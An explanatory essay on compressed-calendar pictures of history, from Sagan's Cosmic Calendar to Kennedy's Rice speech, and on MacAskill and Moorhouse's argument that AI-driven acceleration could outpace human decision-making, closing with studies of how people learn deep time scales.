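# The compressed calendar argument: a century of technological change in a single year, and when to decide about AI

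## What a compressed calendar is, and the argument built on it

A compressed calendar maps a long period of history onto a much shorter one, usually to make the speed of change vivid. One version fits the technological change from 1925 to 2025 into a single year, so that each original year lasts a little over three and a half days. Alexander Fleming discovers penicillin in mid-January. The first atomic bomb explodes in mid-March, James Watson and Francis Crick publish the structure of DNA four weeks later, and astronauts walk on the moon in the second week of June. The World Wide Web opens to the public around the start of September, and ChatGPT appears on Christmas Eve.

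In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use compressed calendars like this one to support an argument about timing. If AI speeds up technology but human deliberation stays as slow as it is today, decisions with lasting consequences will come up faster than anyone can make them well. Governments, companies and researchers should then prepare some of those decisions in advance or limit the pace of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, is the best-known statement of the argument. It fits the same century into a decade, so the one-year version assumes change ten times as fast.

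Compressed calendars are much older than this argument, but most are irrelevant to it because they are *scale calendars*, which only change the units used to show the past. The argument uses an *acceleration thought experiment*, in which one imagines what would happen if events really came faster while people stayed as they are.

### Calendars that only change the units

The purest and most familiar scale calendar is the astronomer Carl Sagan's. In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), and then in the television series *Cosmos* (1980), he drew the history of the universe as one year, with the Big Bang at the start of 1 January and the present at midnight on 31 December. On current estimates of the universe's age, about 13.8 billion years, one second of the calendar stands for roughly 438 years and one day for nearly 38 million. The Solar System forms in September, the last of the large dinosaurs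 die on 30 December, and farming begins about half a minute before the end. An exhibition poster based on the book, *Cosmic Calendar*, presents the calendar as an aid for people, who live a century at most and have trouble grasping cosmic time. It has no other purpose. Drawing the history as a year doesn't change how fast anything happened, and Sagan could have used a month instead without changing any astronomical fact.

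In *Future Shock* (1970), a book about the psychological strain of rapid change, Alvin Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into roughly 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent 650 of those lifetimes in caves. Writing has carried knowledge from one lifetime to the next only during the last 70, ordinary people have seen print only during the last six, and the electric motor belongs to the last two. Most of the goods in daily use date from the 800th. Toffler's lifetimes show how much novelty a single person has experienced, which Sagan's year hides. But they only group years that have already passed, so they don't indicate what the 801st lifetime will hold.

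### Thought experiments in which events come faster

The two devices differ in whether they shrink a human life along with everything else. In Sagan's year, a life of eighty years lasts less than a fifth of a second. Because events shrink in the same proportion, a person in the picture has as much time to think about each one as a real person had. In the one-year century that begins with penicillin in January, a life still lasts eighty years, so someone who is thirty on New Year's Day, before penicillin, is thirty-one when ChatGPT appears.

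| Picture | Span of history | Length in the picture | Ratio | An eighty-year life lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan's Cosmic Calendar | 13.8 billion years | 1 year | 13.8 billion to 1 | under a fifth of a second |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade | 100 years of change | 10 years | 10 to 1 | eighty years |
| The one-year version | 100 years of change | 1 year | 100 to 1 | eighty years |

The ratios in the table may surprise a newcomer. Sagan compresses time by a factor of billions without asking his audience to believe anything new about the world, while an acceleration thought experiment with a ratio of only ten describes a world nobody has lived in.

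The argument depends on only some processes speeding up. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if every historical process accelerated equally, the same events would happen sooner and history would take the same course. Toffler made nearly the same point in 1970, when he said that nobody could observe the change if all processes sped up in unison. He built on the sociologist William Ogburn, who used the term "cultural lag" for the strain that arises when parts of a society change at different rates. Toffler added a second lag, between the pace of the surrounding world and the limited pace at which people respond to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the corresponding idea *asymmetric acceleration*, meaning that technology speeds up while human thought, learning and institutions do not. Relative to technology, this amounts to people slowing down.

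A scale calendar describes how past events are spaced. Anyone can check it against the dates, but it is not a prediction. An acceleration thought experiment supports a conditional claim about the future: if technology sped up this much and people did not, certain troubles would follow. A reader can accept that claim without believing that its condition will be met. Believing that takes separate evidence, which no picture of the past can supply.

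The historian James Harvey Robinson shows how easily a writer can slide from one device into the other. In *The Mind in the Making* (1921) he guessed that humanity had needed at least 500,000 years to reach its present state and compressed them into fifty, so that one year stood for ten thousand. On this scale, people give up hunting and settle down to farm only after forty-nine years. The printing press is two weeks old and the steam engine not quite a week. Robinson wanted to explain why so many beliefs and institutions lag behind what people know, and concluded that the new knowledge was too recent to have had a very deep influence.

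Robinson, however, had asked his readers to imagine a single generation living through all fifty years. People who took up farming last year might well still think like hunters, but real farmers have had some ten thousand years, or hundreds of generations, to change their minds. Robinson may be right that old beliefs persist, and he offers other evidence for it, but this inference depends on compressing history without also compressing human lifetimes.

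### Kennedy at Rice University

President John F. Kennedy's speech defending the American space programme, *The Space Challenge* (1962), is a harder case because so many people know it and it reaches a practical conclusion. He gave it at Rice University in Houston on 12 September 1962. Its central image may not have been his own, since the Kennedy Library's file on the speech, *Address at Rice University, Houston, Texas, 12 September 1962*, includes a draft by his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen.

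Kennedy asked his audience to condense 50,000 years of human history into fifty. One year then stands for a thousand, a month for about 83 and a week for about 19. He said we know very little about the first forty years, except that by the end of them people had learned to wear animal skins. They left their caves ten years ago and learned to write five years ago. (Kennedy called the whole span "recorded history", though his own dates put writing only in the last five years.) Christianity is less than two years old. The printing press arrived this year and the steam engine within the last two months. Electric light, telephones, cars and aeroplanes came last month, and penicillin, television and nuclear power came last week. If the spacecraft then on its way to Venus succeeded, it would get there before midnight. The arithmetic holds up rather well. Mariner 2 passed Venus three months after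 the speech, which is about two hours on Kennedy's scale.

Up to this point Kennedy has only a scale calendar. He then concludes that "such a pace cannot help but create new ills as it dispels old", and goes on to speak of new problems and new dangers. This is a claim about what rapid change does to people, but the calendar shows only that the inventions he chose to list crowd together towards the end. To get from crowding to danger, he needs at least one further premise, that people's ability to deal with inventions has not grown along with the number of inventions. To get from past danger to future danger, he also needs the crowding to continue. Both may be true, but Kennedy argued for neither, and one would hardly expect him to in a speech in a football stadium.

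His practical conclusion needs another premise. He rejected the view of those who would prefer "to rest, to wait", partly because of the fifty years themselves. If they teach anything, he said, it is that nothing can deter people in their quest for knowledge and progress. He added that space exploration would go ahead whether or not the United States joined in, and that a country that hoped to lead others could not stay behind. But a list of past inventions shows only that people made them, not that nobody could have delayed one or that falling behind is worse than the new dangers. A speaker who feared the new dangers more than falling behind could have used the same fifty years to argue for caution.

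Sagan, too, attached a moral to his calendar. In the first episode of *Cosmos*, in a passage reproduced on the web page *The Cosmic Calendar*, he told viewers that what happens in the first second of the next cosmic year depends on what people do now. That second represents more than four centuries. The calendar determines only its length, so the moral rests on Sagan's views about human self-destruction.

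*Technology over the long run* (Max Roser, Our World in Data, 2023) also moves from the history of technology to a claim about the future, in this case about AI. It draws that history as a spiral in which each turn covers 200,000 years. Twelve turns separate the first stone tools from the control of fire. To fit in all the inventions, Roser had to unroll the spiral for the last 12,000 years and stretch it again from 1800 onwards. He then argues that if AI comes to drive innovation alongside human intelligence, change that now takes decades might happen within a year, or even faster. He bases this claim on the idea that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so a technology that adds intelligence could speed up all the others. He does not present the spiral as proof of it.

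### How to measure the speed-up

Claims of this kind need a unit. A *year of progress* is the amount of technological change that one calendar year brought at some stated earlier rate, for instance the average rate between 1925 and 2025. The *acceleration factor* is the number of years of progress divided by the calendar years they take:

acceleration factor = years of progress ÷ calendar years

A century of change in a decade is an acceleration factor of 10 (100 ÷ 10), and a century in a year is a factor of 100. Roser's "decades" within a year imply a factor of 20 or more. Kennedy's ratio of a thousand to one is not an acceleration factor, because nothing in his capsule takes less time than it really took.

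Two more quantities connect the factor to decisions. *Lead time* is the calendar time an institution needs to make a decision and carry it out. *Warning time* is the calendar time between the first clear sign of a problem and the deadline for deciding what to do about it. An institution acts in time only if its lead time is no longer than the warning time.

Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law and bring it into force, and a dangerous technology would have given ten years' warning at the old rate of progress. The legislature has eight years to spare. At an acceleration factor of 10, those ten years of progress take one calendar year, and the law takes effect a year too late. At a factor of 100, the warning lasts about five weeks, and technology advances by two hundred years' worth of progress before the law takes effect. This calculation assumes that the length of the warning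 depends entirely on the pace of technology, which has no effect on how long the law takes. It is the extreme case of asymmetric acceleration, and real cases will be less asymmetric.

This difficulty cannot arise in a scale calendar, because everything shrinks by the same factor. On Kennedy's scale, the ten years of warning become less than four days and the two years of lawmaking become less than eighteen hours, so the legislature still has five times as long as it needs.

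### The argument in five premises

AI could produce such a speed-up by doing research. The supply of skilled researchers has limited how fast technology advances, and that supply grows by only a few per cent a year. If AI systems could do the same work, total *research effort* (all the useful thinking that people and machines put into research, measured in equivalent human researchers) could grow many times faster. However, some of the work consists of *serial steps*, which cannot start until earlier ones have finished, so extra workers do not shorten them.

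MacAskill and Moorhouse defend each of the following premises in some form, though they do not number them:

1. AI will greatly speed up technological progress.
2. Faster technological progress brings consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions faster.
3. Human deliberation and human institutions will not speed up to match.
4. People make worse decisions when they have too little time.
5. People cannot leave all of these decisions for later.

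Conclusion: people should therefore prepare some of these decisions now, or slow the pace of AI development.

The first premise is a forecast that includes the acceleration factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse make it conditional on a default path, in which developers keep enlarging AI systems and nobody agrees to slow down.

The second premise concerns political choices that new technology forces on people and that are hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these "grand challenges", and their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rule with the help of AI, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might matter morally. Not every new technology forces a choice, and many of the choices that do arise are easy to undo. Reversibility matters because societies have usually learned to live with a technology by making mistakes and then correcting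 them, so a hasty decision does less harm if it can still be corrected.

The third premise makes the speed-up asymmetric. Without it, the argument describes a uniform speed-up, in which everything happens sooner but otherwise unchanged. The fourth premise is needed to show that a shortage of time is harmful. Someone could accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, arguing that long deliberation often adds little.

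The fifth premise addresses the most natural reply, which is that if AI becomes so capable, we can hand it the hard questions when they come up. *Deferral* means leaving a problem for later in the expectation that more capable AI will help solve it. The premise is only that deferral fails for some decisions, for example because they fall due before capable and trustworthy AI exists.

The conclusion is therefore modest. It applies to some unspecified decisions and leaves open which of two remedies to use. People can gain time by doing part of the deciding early, or they can gain it later through *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work and institutions can keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly argue for the first, concluding that preparation should begin now. They explicitly do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than ordinary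 progress, only that it would bring its own difficulties.

The five premises don't specify an acceleration factor, and the choice of factor changes how plausible each premise is. The third premise is easier to accept at a factor of 100 than at 10, because institutions that might conceivably learn to work ten times faster would have to work a hundred times faster to keep up. The first premise is much harder to accept, because AI would have to deliver a century of technological change in one year instead of ten. Evidence that AI could do this in a decade is therefore not enough to show that it could do it in a year.

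## A century in a decade and a century in a year, worked through

MacAskill and Moorhouse introduce the argument of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by listing what people discovered, built and came to believe between 1925 and 2025, then asking the reader to imagine all of it happening in the ten years after 1925. The list includes the atomic bomb, penicillin and the internet, as well as game theory, high-yield crops, decolonisation, fascism, feminism and existentialism.

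### The century in ten years

At this speed, pilots make the first non-stop flight across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Chemists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and physicists test the first atomic bomb around 200 days later. The number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold in four years. (This is what one gets from the usual rule of thumb, a doubling every two years, because forty years of real history contain twenty doublings.)

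MacAskill and Moorhouse also compress political events. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write their constitutions within a year, and the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in less than eight months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 stand-off over Soviet nuclear missiles, takes 31 hours. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year on average.

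Most of these figures match the historical dates, but the 200 days is too low. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann carried out the decisive fission experiment on 17 December 1938, and the first bomb test took place 2,403 days later, on 16 July 1945. A tenth of that is 240 days. The three months for the Manhattan Project is also slightly low. The US Army formally set up the project on 13 August 1942, which gives 109 days, or about three and a half months. Neither correction matters much to the argument.

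### The century in one year

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not work out the one-year version. If the hundred years from the start of 1925 to the end of 2024 are compressed into 365 days, each historical year takes 3.65 days, each month a little over seven hours, and each day about fourteen minutes.

Hahn and Strassmann discover fission on 20 February, and Germany invades Poland three days later. The US Army sets up the Manhattan Project on 6 March. The first atomic bomb test comes on 16 March, and a bomb falls on Hiroshima in the early hours of the 17th. The Nagasaki bomb follows 43 minutes later. Japan signs its surrender the same morning, and the United Nations comes into existence before midnight. By the end of the month the Soviet Union has its own bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins at about ten in the evening on 18 May and ends soon after one in the morning. On 8 June governments sign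 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Moon landing comes four days later.

| Interval | Real duration | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First non-stop Pacific flight (5 October 1931) to Moon landing (20 July 1969) | 37.8 years | 3.8 years | 138 days |
| Discovery of fission (17 December 1938) to first bomb test (16 July 1945) | 6.6 years | 240 days | 24 days |
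| Second World War (1 September 1939 to 2 September 1945) | 6 years | 219 days | 22 days |
| Start of the Manhattan Project (13 August 1942) to Hiroshima (6 August 1945) | 3 years | 109 days | 11 days |
| Hiroshima to first Soviet bomb test (29 August 1949) | 4.1 years | 148 days | 15 days |
| Cuban Missile Crisis (16 to 28 October 1962) | 13 days | 31 hours | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| Hiroshima to signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1 July 1968) | 22.9 years | 2.3 years | 12 weeks |

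The tenfold column describes a hectic decade, but one that might still look familiar to a government. The first use of nuclear weapons and the main treaty to limit their spread would be two years and a few months apart. In the hundredfold column, a head of government could leave for a fortnight's holiday in March before the Manhattan Project had built anything, and return to a world with nuclear weapons, a new international order and the beginnings of the Cold War.

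### Why a uniform speed-up would change nothing

The table divides every duration by the same number, so it cannot show by itself that anything would go wrong. If everything ran ten times as fast, including thought, speech, ageing and the rotation of the Earth, President Kennedy's advisers would still see thirteen sunrises during the missile crisis and hold the same number of meetings. Their watches would run fast too, so they could not detect the change. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, doubted whether such a speed-up had a clear meaning. MacAskill agreed that this was a real philosophical question.

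In a milder version, the sun moves at its normal speed and only human activity speeds up. People would notice that the days seemed longer. But if they thought, talked and travelled ten times as fast, they would give each decision as much consideration as they did in reality, and there would be no reason to expect them to decide differently.

The 31-hour crisis alarms readers because they assume that Kennedy thinks at his normal speed. His brother Robert assumed the same in a remark quoted by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a riskier course. The argument therefore depends on asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thinking does not. This affects how to read the table, because some rows mainly measure research and engineering, such as the time from fission to the bomb, while others mainly measure how long people took to agree, which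 shrinks only if people speed up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty belongs with the latter. If technology accelerated and diplomats did not, the treaty would still be signed 22.9 years after Hiroshima, rather than twelve weeks after. In that time technology would advance by 229 years' worth of progress at tenfold and by nearly 2,300 at hundredfold. Counting from Hiroshima is too pessimistic, because for much of that time few governments saw the treaty as urgent, and faster technology would have changed their minds sooner. A fairer starting point is December 1961, when the UN General Assembly approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement of this kind. The signing came about 6.6 years later, which is still some 66 years of progress at tenfold and some 660 at hundredfold. The compressed dates in the table therefore understate the problem for decisions like this one.

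### Awake for ten minutes a day

MacAskill and Moorhouse also illustrate the asymmetry a second way. They imagine that technology advances at its historical pace from 1925 to 2025, but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

The figure comes from dividing a normal waking day by ten. A person who sleeps for seven hours and twenty minutes is awake for 1,000 minutes, so:

waking minutes per day = 1,000 ÷ acceleration factor

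A factor of 10 gives 100 minutes, which is one hour and forty minutes. A factor of 100 gives ten minutes.

The two pictures are equivalent because both give a person the same amount of waking time for each year of progress. At the old rate, that is about 6,080 hours. It falls to about 608 hours in the tenfold case and 61 in the hundredfold case, whether technology has sped up or people sleep through most of the day. In the interview, MacAskill gave a third variant, in which people stay awake but think ten times more slowly, and explained that "a speedup in one way is the same as a slowdown in another."

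At ten minutes a day, a two-hour cabinet meeting would use up twelve days of its members' waking time. A minister who needed ten hours to read the background papers on a new weapon would take two months to finish them, even doing nothing else.

The picture of sleeping people captures the shortage of thinking time well, but the equivalence fails for delays that a rule fixes in calendar days, and the picture leaves out most of their effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies had announced their trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. In the sleepy world technology moves at its old pace, so fifteen days of progress happen during the notice period.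 With tenfold acceleration, the same fifteen days contain 150 days of progress at the old pace, and with hundredfold acceleration they contain more than four years.

### The real year 1925, with only the technology sped up

A stricter test of the one-year version speeds up only the technology and keeps politics as they were in 1925. This scenario is stranger and less familiar than the compressed calendar.

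Calvin Coolidge is president throughout the compressed year, and the country holds no federal general election. The House of Representatives adjourns on 4 March and, as in the real 1925, does not meet again until 7 December. In that time, technology advances from where it stood at the start of 1942 to where it stood in early 2018. The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the World Wide Web all arrive while the House is away. Coolidge could have recalled it early, and surely would have, but only if somebody had noticed in time that a recall was necessary.

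Diplomats did sign an important agreement on weapons that year, a protocol against the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, in Geneva on 17 June 1925. On the hundredfold calendar, nuclear weapons would have existed for exactly three months by then, and the protocol would not have mentioned them.

At a tenfold speedup, the mismatch is smaller but still large. American voters choose a president twice in the decade, in 1928 and 1932. When Adolf Hitler becomes chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, technology has reached the level of late 2005.

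These examples show how much technology could change between two dates that people had fixed in advance. They aren't guesses about what would have happened. Hitler might never have become chancellor in a world that had nuclear weapons in 1927, and a Congress that saw new weapons in March would have changed its timetable.

### Events that people made

The main weakness of the original picture is that it compresses the spread of fascism, decolonisation and several waves of feminism along with the invention of the transistor. People made these political and social changes by persuading, organising and fighting one another, often over decades. Independence movements had to recruit members and train leaders. Some attitudes changed partly because older people died and younger ones replaced them. If human beings do not speed up, most of these changes do not speed up either.

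The same difficulty affects some of the most dramatic details. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer on a submarine near Cuba, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. But better computers or faster aircraft elsewhere would not shorten an argument between two men in a submarine. A weapon that left them less time to argue could shorten it, but whether new technology would bring such weapons is a separate question.

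Wiblin raised a similar point in the interview, suggesting that people might expect events to play out completely differently because only some things can speed up. He then answered on MacAskill's behalf that this was exactly the point, and MacAskill agreed. This answer is only partly satisfactory. It explains why institutions would fall behind, but it also means that we should not count thirty new constitutions or a seven-month world war among the things they would have to cope with, which leaves considerably fewer events in the accelerated decade.

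The compressed period would still include politics, because some political events are responses to technology. No one can negotiate over nuclear weapons before they exist, and governments have to respond to a rival's bomb test whenever it comes. Political events can also cluster without any acceleration. Seventeen African states became independent in 1960 alone, more than half of the thirty that MacAskill and Moorhouse present as a symptom of tenfold acceleration. The compressed calendar is most reliable for choices that a new technology forces on governments, such as what to do about the bomb, and least reliable for movements that happened to occur in the same century.

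### Choosing the events afterwards

Anyone who draws up such a calendar today knows, as people at the time did not, which of the century's events would turn out to matter. The calendar leaves out the inventions that looked important but came to nothing, so it makes the century look like an orderly series of momentous decisions.

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and three colleagues, 2019) measured how well people judge the importance of events as they happen. It used 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, historians had selected 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of US foreign policy. The researchers scored each cable by how important its author apparently thought it was, using signs such as its secrecy classification and whether the author had marked it for senior officials.

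The cable writers' judgements were informative. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. When the researchers compared equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, the score separated the two groups well. In the full collection, the score was of little use because unimportant cables outnumbered important ones by more than a thousand to one. The highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring to enter the official record. A machine-learning model that also read the text did about four times better on a standard measure of accuracy but still missed many of the cables that the historians chose.

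Diplomatic cables are not inventions, so the comparison has limits. Risi and Sharma acknowledge that people immediately hailed the Moon landing and the structure of DNA as historic. People also recognized the importance of fission quickly. By August 1939, less than eight months after its discovery, Albert Einstein had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs.

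The objection from hindsight is correct, but I think it barely weakens the argument and may even strengthen it. People living through the compressed year would face fewer obvious turning points than the calendar suggests, but they would have to find the real ones among a huge number of developments that led nowhere, in a hundredth of the usual time. Einstein's letter would still have been fast by human standards. But at the hundredfold rate, almost 67 years of progress would have passed while a scientist worked at normal speed for eight months.

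### Fast fields and slow fields

A real acceleration would also be uneven. MacAskill calls this the most important difference between the historical picture and what he expects. He thinks AI could bring very fast progress wherever researchers can work by reasoning, simulation or the study of existing data, as in mathematics, computer science and parts of biology, materials science and social science. Progress would be much slower where it depends on regulators, physical experiments or large machines. AI might invent thousands of promising drugs, but doctors would still have to test them on people. His most extreme example is an ideal trial of how eating habits early in life affect life expectancy. It would take about seventy years, so if a century of progress were compressed into one year, about one seventieth of the trial would be finished in that time.

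The unevenness might be greater still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow AI capabilities, such as finding better algorithms for training AI, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. It argues that narrow capabilities could be used to improve themselves at an accelerating rate without progress outside the laboratory speeding up to match.

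A single acceleration factor doesn't show how much the speedup varies between fields. If ten fields count equally, an average of 10 could mean that every field moves ten times as fast, or that two fields move 45 times as fast and the other eight barely speed up.

The unevenness affects which decisions would arrive early, so MacAskill seems too quick to say that it has no immediate upshots. Suppose biologists could design both a dangerous virus and a vaccine against it by computer. The vaccine would need clinical trials before anyone could responsibly use it, but someone could release the virus without running any. Slow fields would then delay the remedy but not the threat, so they would not give society extra time.

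The historical picture also has no equivalent of AI advice, which makes it unfair to optimists on this point. In the one-year century, ChatGPT appears on 24 December, too late to help with decisions about the atomic bomb. If AI caused the acceleration, officials could consult capable AI systems from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advisers might help significantly, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a limit.

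### The medieval king

In the interview, MacAskill went further than a century in a decade, saying that the decade might bring many centuries of progress, or even a thousand years. He described a medieval king living through such a decade. The king has to replace his bows and arrows with atomic weapons to meet an ideological threat from a country he has never heard of, while still coming to terms with learning that his god does not exist and that he is descended from monkeys.

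A thousand years of change in ten years is an acceleration factor of 100, the same as a century in a year, but it lasts ten times as long. If the changes from 1025 to 2025 had happened at this speed, starting in 1025, they would all have fallen within the reign of one king, Cnut, who ruled England until late 1035. Charles Darwin would have published *On the Origin of Species* in the ninth year, and the first atomic bomb would have exploded about ten months later.

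How badly people cope with change depends on its speed, how far it goes in total, and what they know when it begins. Coolidge's officials in 1925 already had telephones, newspapers, government scientists and the League of Nations. They would have been overwhelmed, but they could have understood what a bomb was. The king would have too little time and would also lack the concepts to understand what was happening.

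None of this makes fast progress worse than slow progress. The century that MacAskill and Moorhouse compress brought antibiotics and high-yield crops as well as the atomic bomb, and compression would bring the benefits sooner too. In the interview, MacAskill repeated that he was not ranking fast progress below slow, but added that he expects the change to be too fast and would like to slow it down. In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one of its authors ranked three futures. The best was a competent, well-prepared society that kept making discoveries, the second was an indefinite halt to the kinds of research that might produce surprises, and the worst was an unprepared society that learned a great deal all at once.

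## What people learn from compressed time scales

A compressed calendar is supposed to give its audience a sense of proportion, but nobody seems to have tested whether the century in a decade does so. The best evidence comes from geology classes, where teachers have long represented the Earth's 4.6 billion years as a day, a year or a roll of toilet paper. Even there, testing came late. *Timeline and Time Scale Cognition Experiments for a Geological Interpretative Exhibit* (2009), which describes the trial of a walking timeline with 70 people, noted that it was still not fully known how well ordinary timelines work.

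In later experiments, people usually got the order of events right but were much worse at judging how far apart the events were. Training helped somewhat, but it had to involve more than looking at a diagram.

### Right order, wrong distances

Students tend to place ancient events too close to the present. Psychologists call this error forward telescoping and had already found it in people's memories of the previous fifty years. *Extreme Variability and Forward Telescoping in University Students' Estimates*, from SERC, a centre for science teaching, describes how students dated seven events in the history of life. Those with a stronger background in the subject, including 19 who had taken a college course on evolution, were hardly more accurate than the others.

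Part of the trouble is that many people misjudge large numbers in general. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to mark large numbers on a line. About half placed them in proportion. Nearly all the others put one million roughly halfway between one thousand and one billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along.

In *Dealing with Big Numbers*, Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016) attribute such errors to the categories people use when they don't know an exact value. Someone who knows only that dinosaurs lived "really long ago" has no reason to put them closer to the first humans than to the first cells. People should guess better if they have more categories with clearer boundaries.

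The standard textbook chart of geologic time causes another error. It gives most of its height to the last 542 million years, which geologists divide finely, and squeezes the four billion years before that into a strip at the bottom. Students then read durations off the page as if the scale were even. Resnick, Shipley and colleagues (2012), in *Examining the Representation and Understanding of Large Magnitudes*, used a test question about this chart. In earlier work, the most common wrong answer to it was that the Phanerozoic, the last 542 million years, lasted much longer than the Proterozoic, which lasted nearly two billion. Students chose that answer even though the chart showed the dates.

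An evenly scaled calendar avoids this mistake but requires a huge leap in scale. Resnick, Fay and colleagues (2012), in *Using Analogies to Teach about Time*, a guide for geology teachers, warn that people find it hard to map 4.6 billion years onto one day or one year. A 20-metre string has the same problem. Each millimetre stands for 230,000 years, so even the smallest mark a student can see covers a span too long to imagine. Calendars and clocks also have equal months and hours, which may lead students to expect equally regular divisions in Earth's history.

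### Building the scale in steps

Resnick and her co-workers developed a method called *hierarchical alignment* to break the leap into smaller steps. A learner draws ten timelines, each one metre long and ending at the present. The first covers the learner's own life and the last covers the whole history of the Earth. On each new timeline, the learner also works out where the earlier ones would begin. The table uses the spans from the 2016 experiment.

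| Timeline | Years covered | One centimetre stands for | Ratio to the previous line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 20 | 10 weeks | – |
| Human lifespan | 75 | 9 months | 3.8 |
| American history | 519 | 5 years | 6.9 |
| Recorded history | 5,512 | 55 years | 10.6 |
| Human evolution | 6 million | 60,000 years | 1,090 |
| Cenozoic (since the dinosaurs died out) | 65 million | 650,000 years | 10.8 |
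| Phanerozoic | 542 million | 5.4 million years | 8.3 |
| From the start of the Proterozoic | 2.5 billion | 25 million years | 4.6 |
| From the start of the Archean | 3.8 billion | 38 million years | 1.5 |
| The whole history of the Earth | 4.6 billion | 46 million years | 1.2 |

On the last line, the time since the dinosaurs died out takes up 1.4 centimetres, and all of recorded history takes up about a thousandth of a millimetre. Learners have to take the second figure on trust unless they have drawn the earlier lines, where a lifetime takes up 1.4 centimetres of the line for recorded history, and recorded history takes up less than a millimetre of the line for human evolution.

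Resnick and colleagues first tried the method on 107 students in an introductory geology course. Forty-nine took a laboratory class on rock layers, shortened to half an hour, and then spent an hour and a half drawing the timelines. The other 58 took the full two-hour class, which also taught them to match time to distance on a page. A month later, both groups answered the same questions in an exam.

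One question offered five timelines with the same four events in different places. The trained students were less likely to choose a timeline that was wrong by billions of years (χ² = 6.08, p = 0.01, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24), but no more likely to choose the correct one. They also did better on the question about the textbook chart, although the difference was barely significant. The groups did equally well on a question that required no sense of duration, so the trained students had probably not just worked harder. But the evidence comes from two exam questions, and the lead researcher taught the timeline exercise herself.

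The 2016 experiment was better controlled. Resnick and colleagues taught 80 undergraduates about geologic time and then about distances from the Earth to other bodies in the solar system, the furthest being the dwarf planet Makemake, 4.8 billion miles away. For each subject, the students spent about 45 minutes either drawing the ten lines or doing puzzles in which they put labelled pieces of paper in order, which is closer to ordinary teaching. The four groups of twenty did lines for both subjects, puzzles for both, lines then puzzles, or puzzles then lines. Afterwards everyone marked events and objects on blank lines 173.5 millimetres long.

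The teaching method accounted for about 12% of the variation in errors about time and 18% in errors about distance (partial eta squared). Students who had learned distances with the ten lines placed planets more accurately than those who had done only puzzles. On time, only students who had used the lines for both subjects did clearly better than the puzzles-only group, so 45 minutes of drawing timelines was apparently not enough. The four groups did not differ on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

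The remaining errors were large. In her doctoral dissertation, *Role of Linear Representation of Large Magnitudes on Understanding and Estimation*, Resnick (2013) reports that students who had drawn lines for both subjects misplaced the first dinosaurs by an average of 54 millimetres, or about 1.4 billion years. Those who had done only puzzles misplaced them by an average of 86 millimetres, or about 2.3 billion years. Half of the best-trained group still put the dinosaurs near the middle of the line, although they belong within a centimetre of the present.

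Most people only look at a compressed calendar, and a later experiment by the same researchers suggests that looking may achieve nothing. The experiment followed the geology course through three semesters with two teachers. One teacher had students use handheld clickers to guess where each geological period belonged on an evenly scaled line, then showed them the answer. The exercise took about thirty seconds at the start of each of ten lectures, and exam scores were higher than in an earlier semester without it. The other teacher showed the correct line without asking for a guess, and scores in those classes were lower than before, by 0.57 standard deviations in one semester and 0.87 in the next.

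I would not conclude from this that pictures do harm. The researchers compared different semesters without randomly assigning students to them, so something else may have lowered the scores. Having people guess and then correcting them still seems to be the important part. Someone presenting the century in a decade could easily do this by asking the audience how long the Second World War would last on that scale before giving the answer.

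### Objections to clocks and calendars

Some writers on palaeontology and geology think these metaphors are wrong in principle. Finkelman, in *Stop the Clocks (and the Other Geologic Timescale Metaphors, Too)!*, argues that felt time doesn't add up the way visible length does. Two metre sticks look twice as long as one, but two days don't feel twice as long as one. Summers seem to get shorter as people grow older, so more experience of time makes people worse, if anything, at imagining spans they haven't lived through. On this view, telling someone to think of everything that happened last year and imagine two billion such years is useless.

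The geologist Marcia Bjornerud has a different complaint. In Nautilus' *Geology Makes You Time-Literate*, an excerpt from her 2018 book *Timefulness*, she calls the 24-hour version of the Earth's history "wrongheaded, and even irresponsible". She argues that putting all human history into the last fraction of a second makes people feel insignificant and lets them overlook how much damage they have done in that time. The comparison also hides their kinship with living things that have been around since at least 6 a.m. on this clock, and it ends at midnight, as if there were no future.

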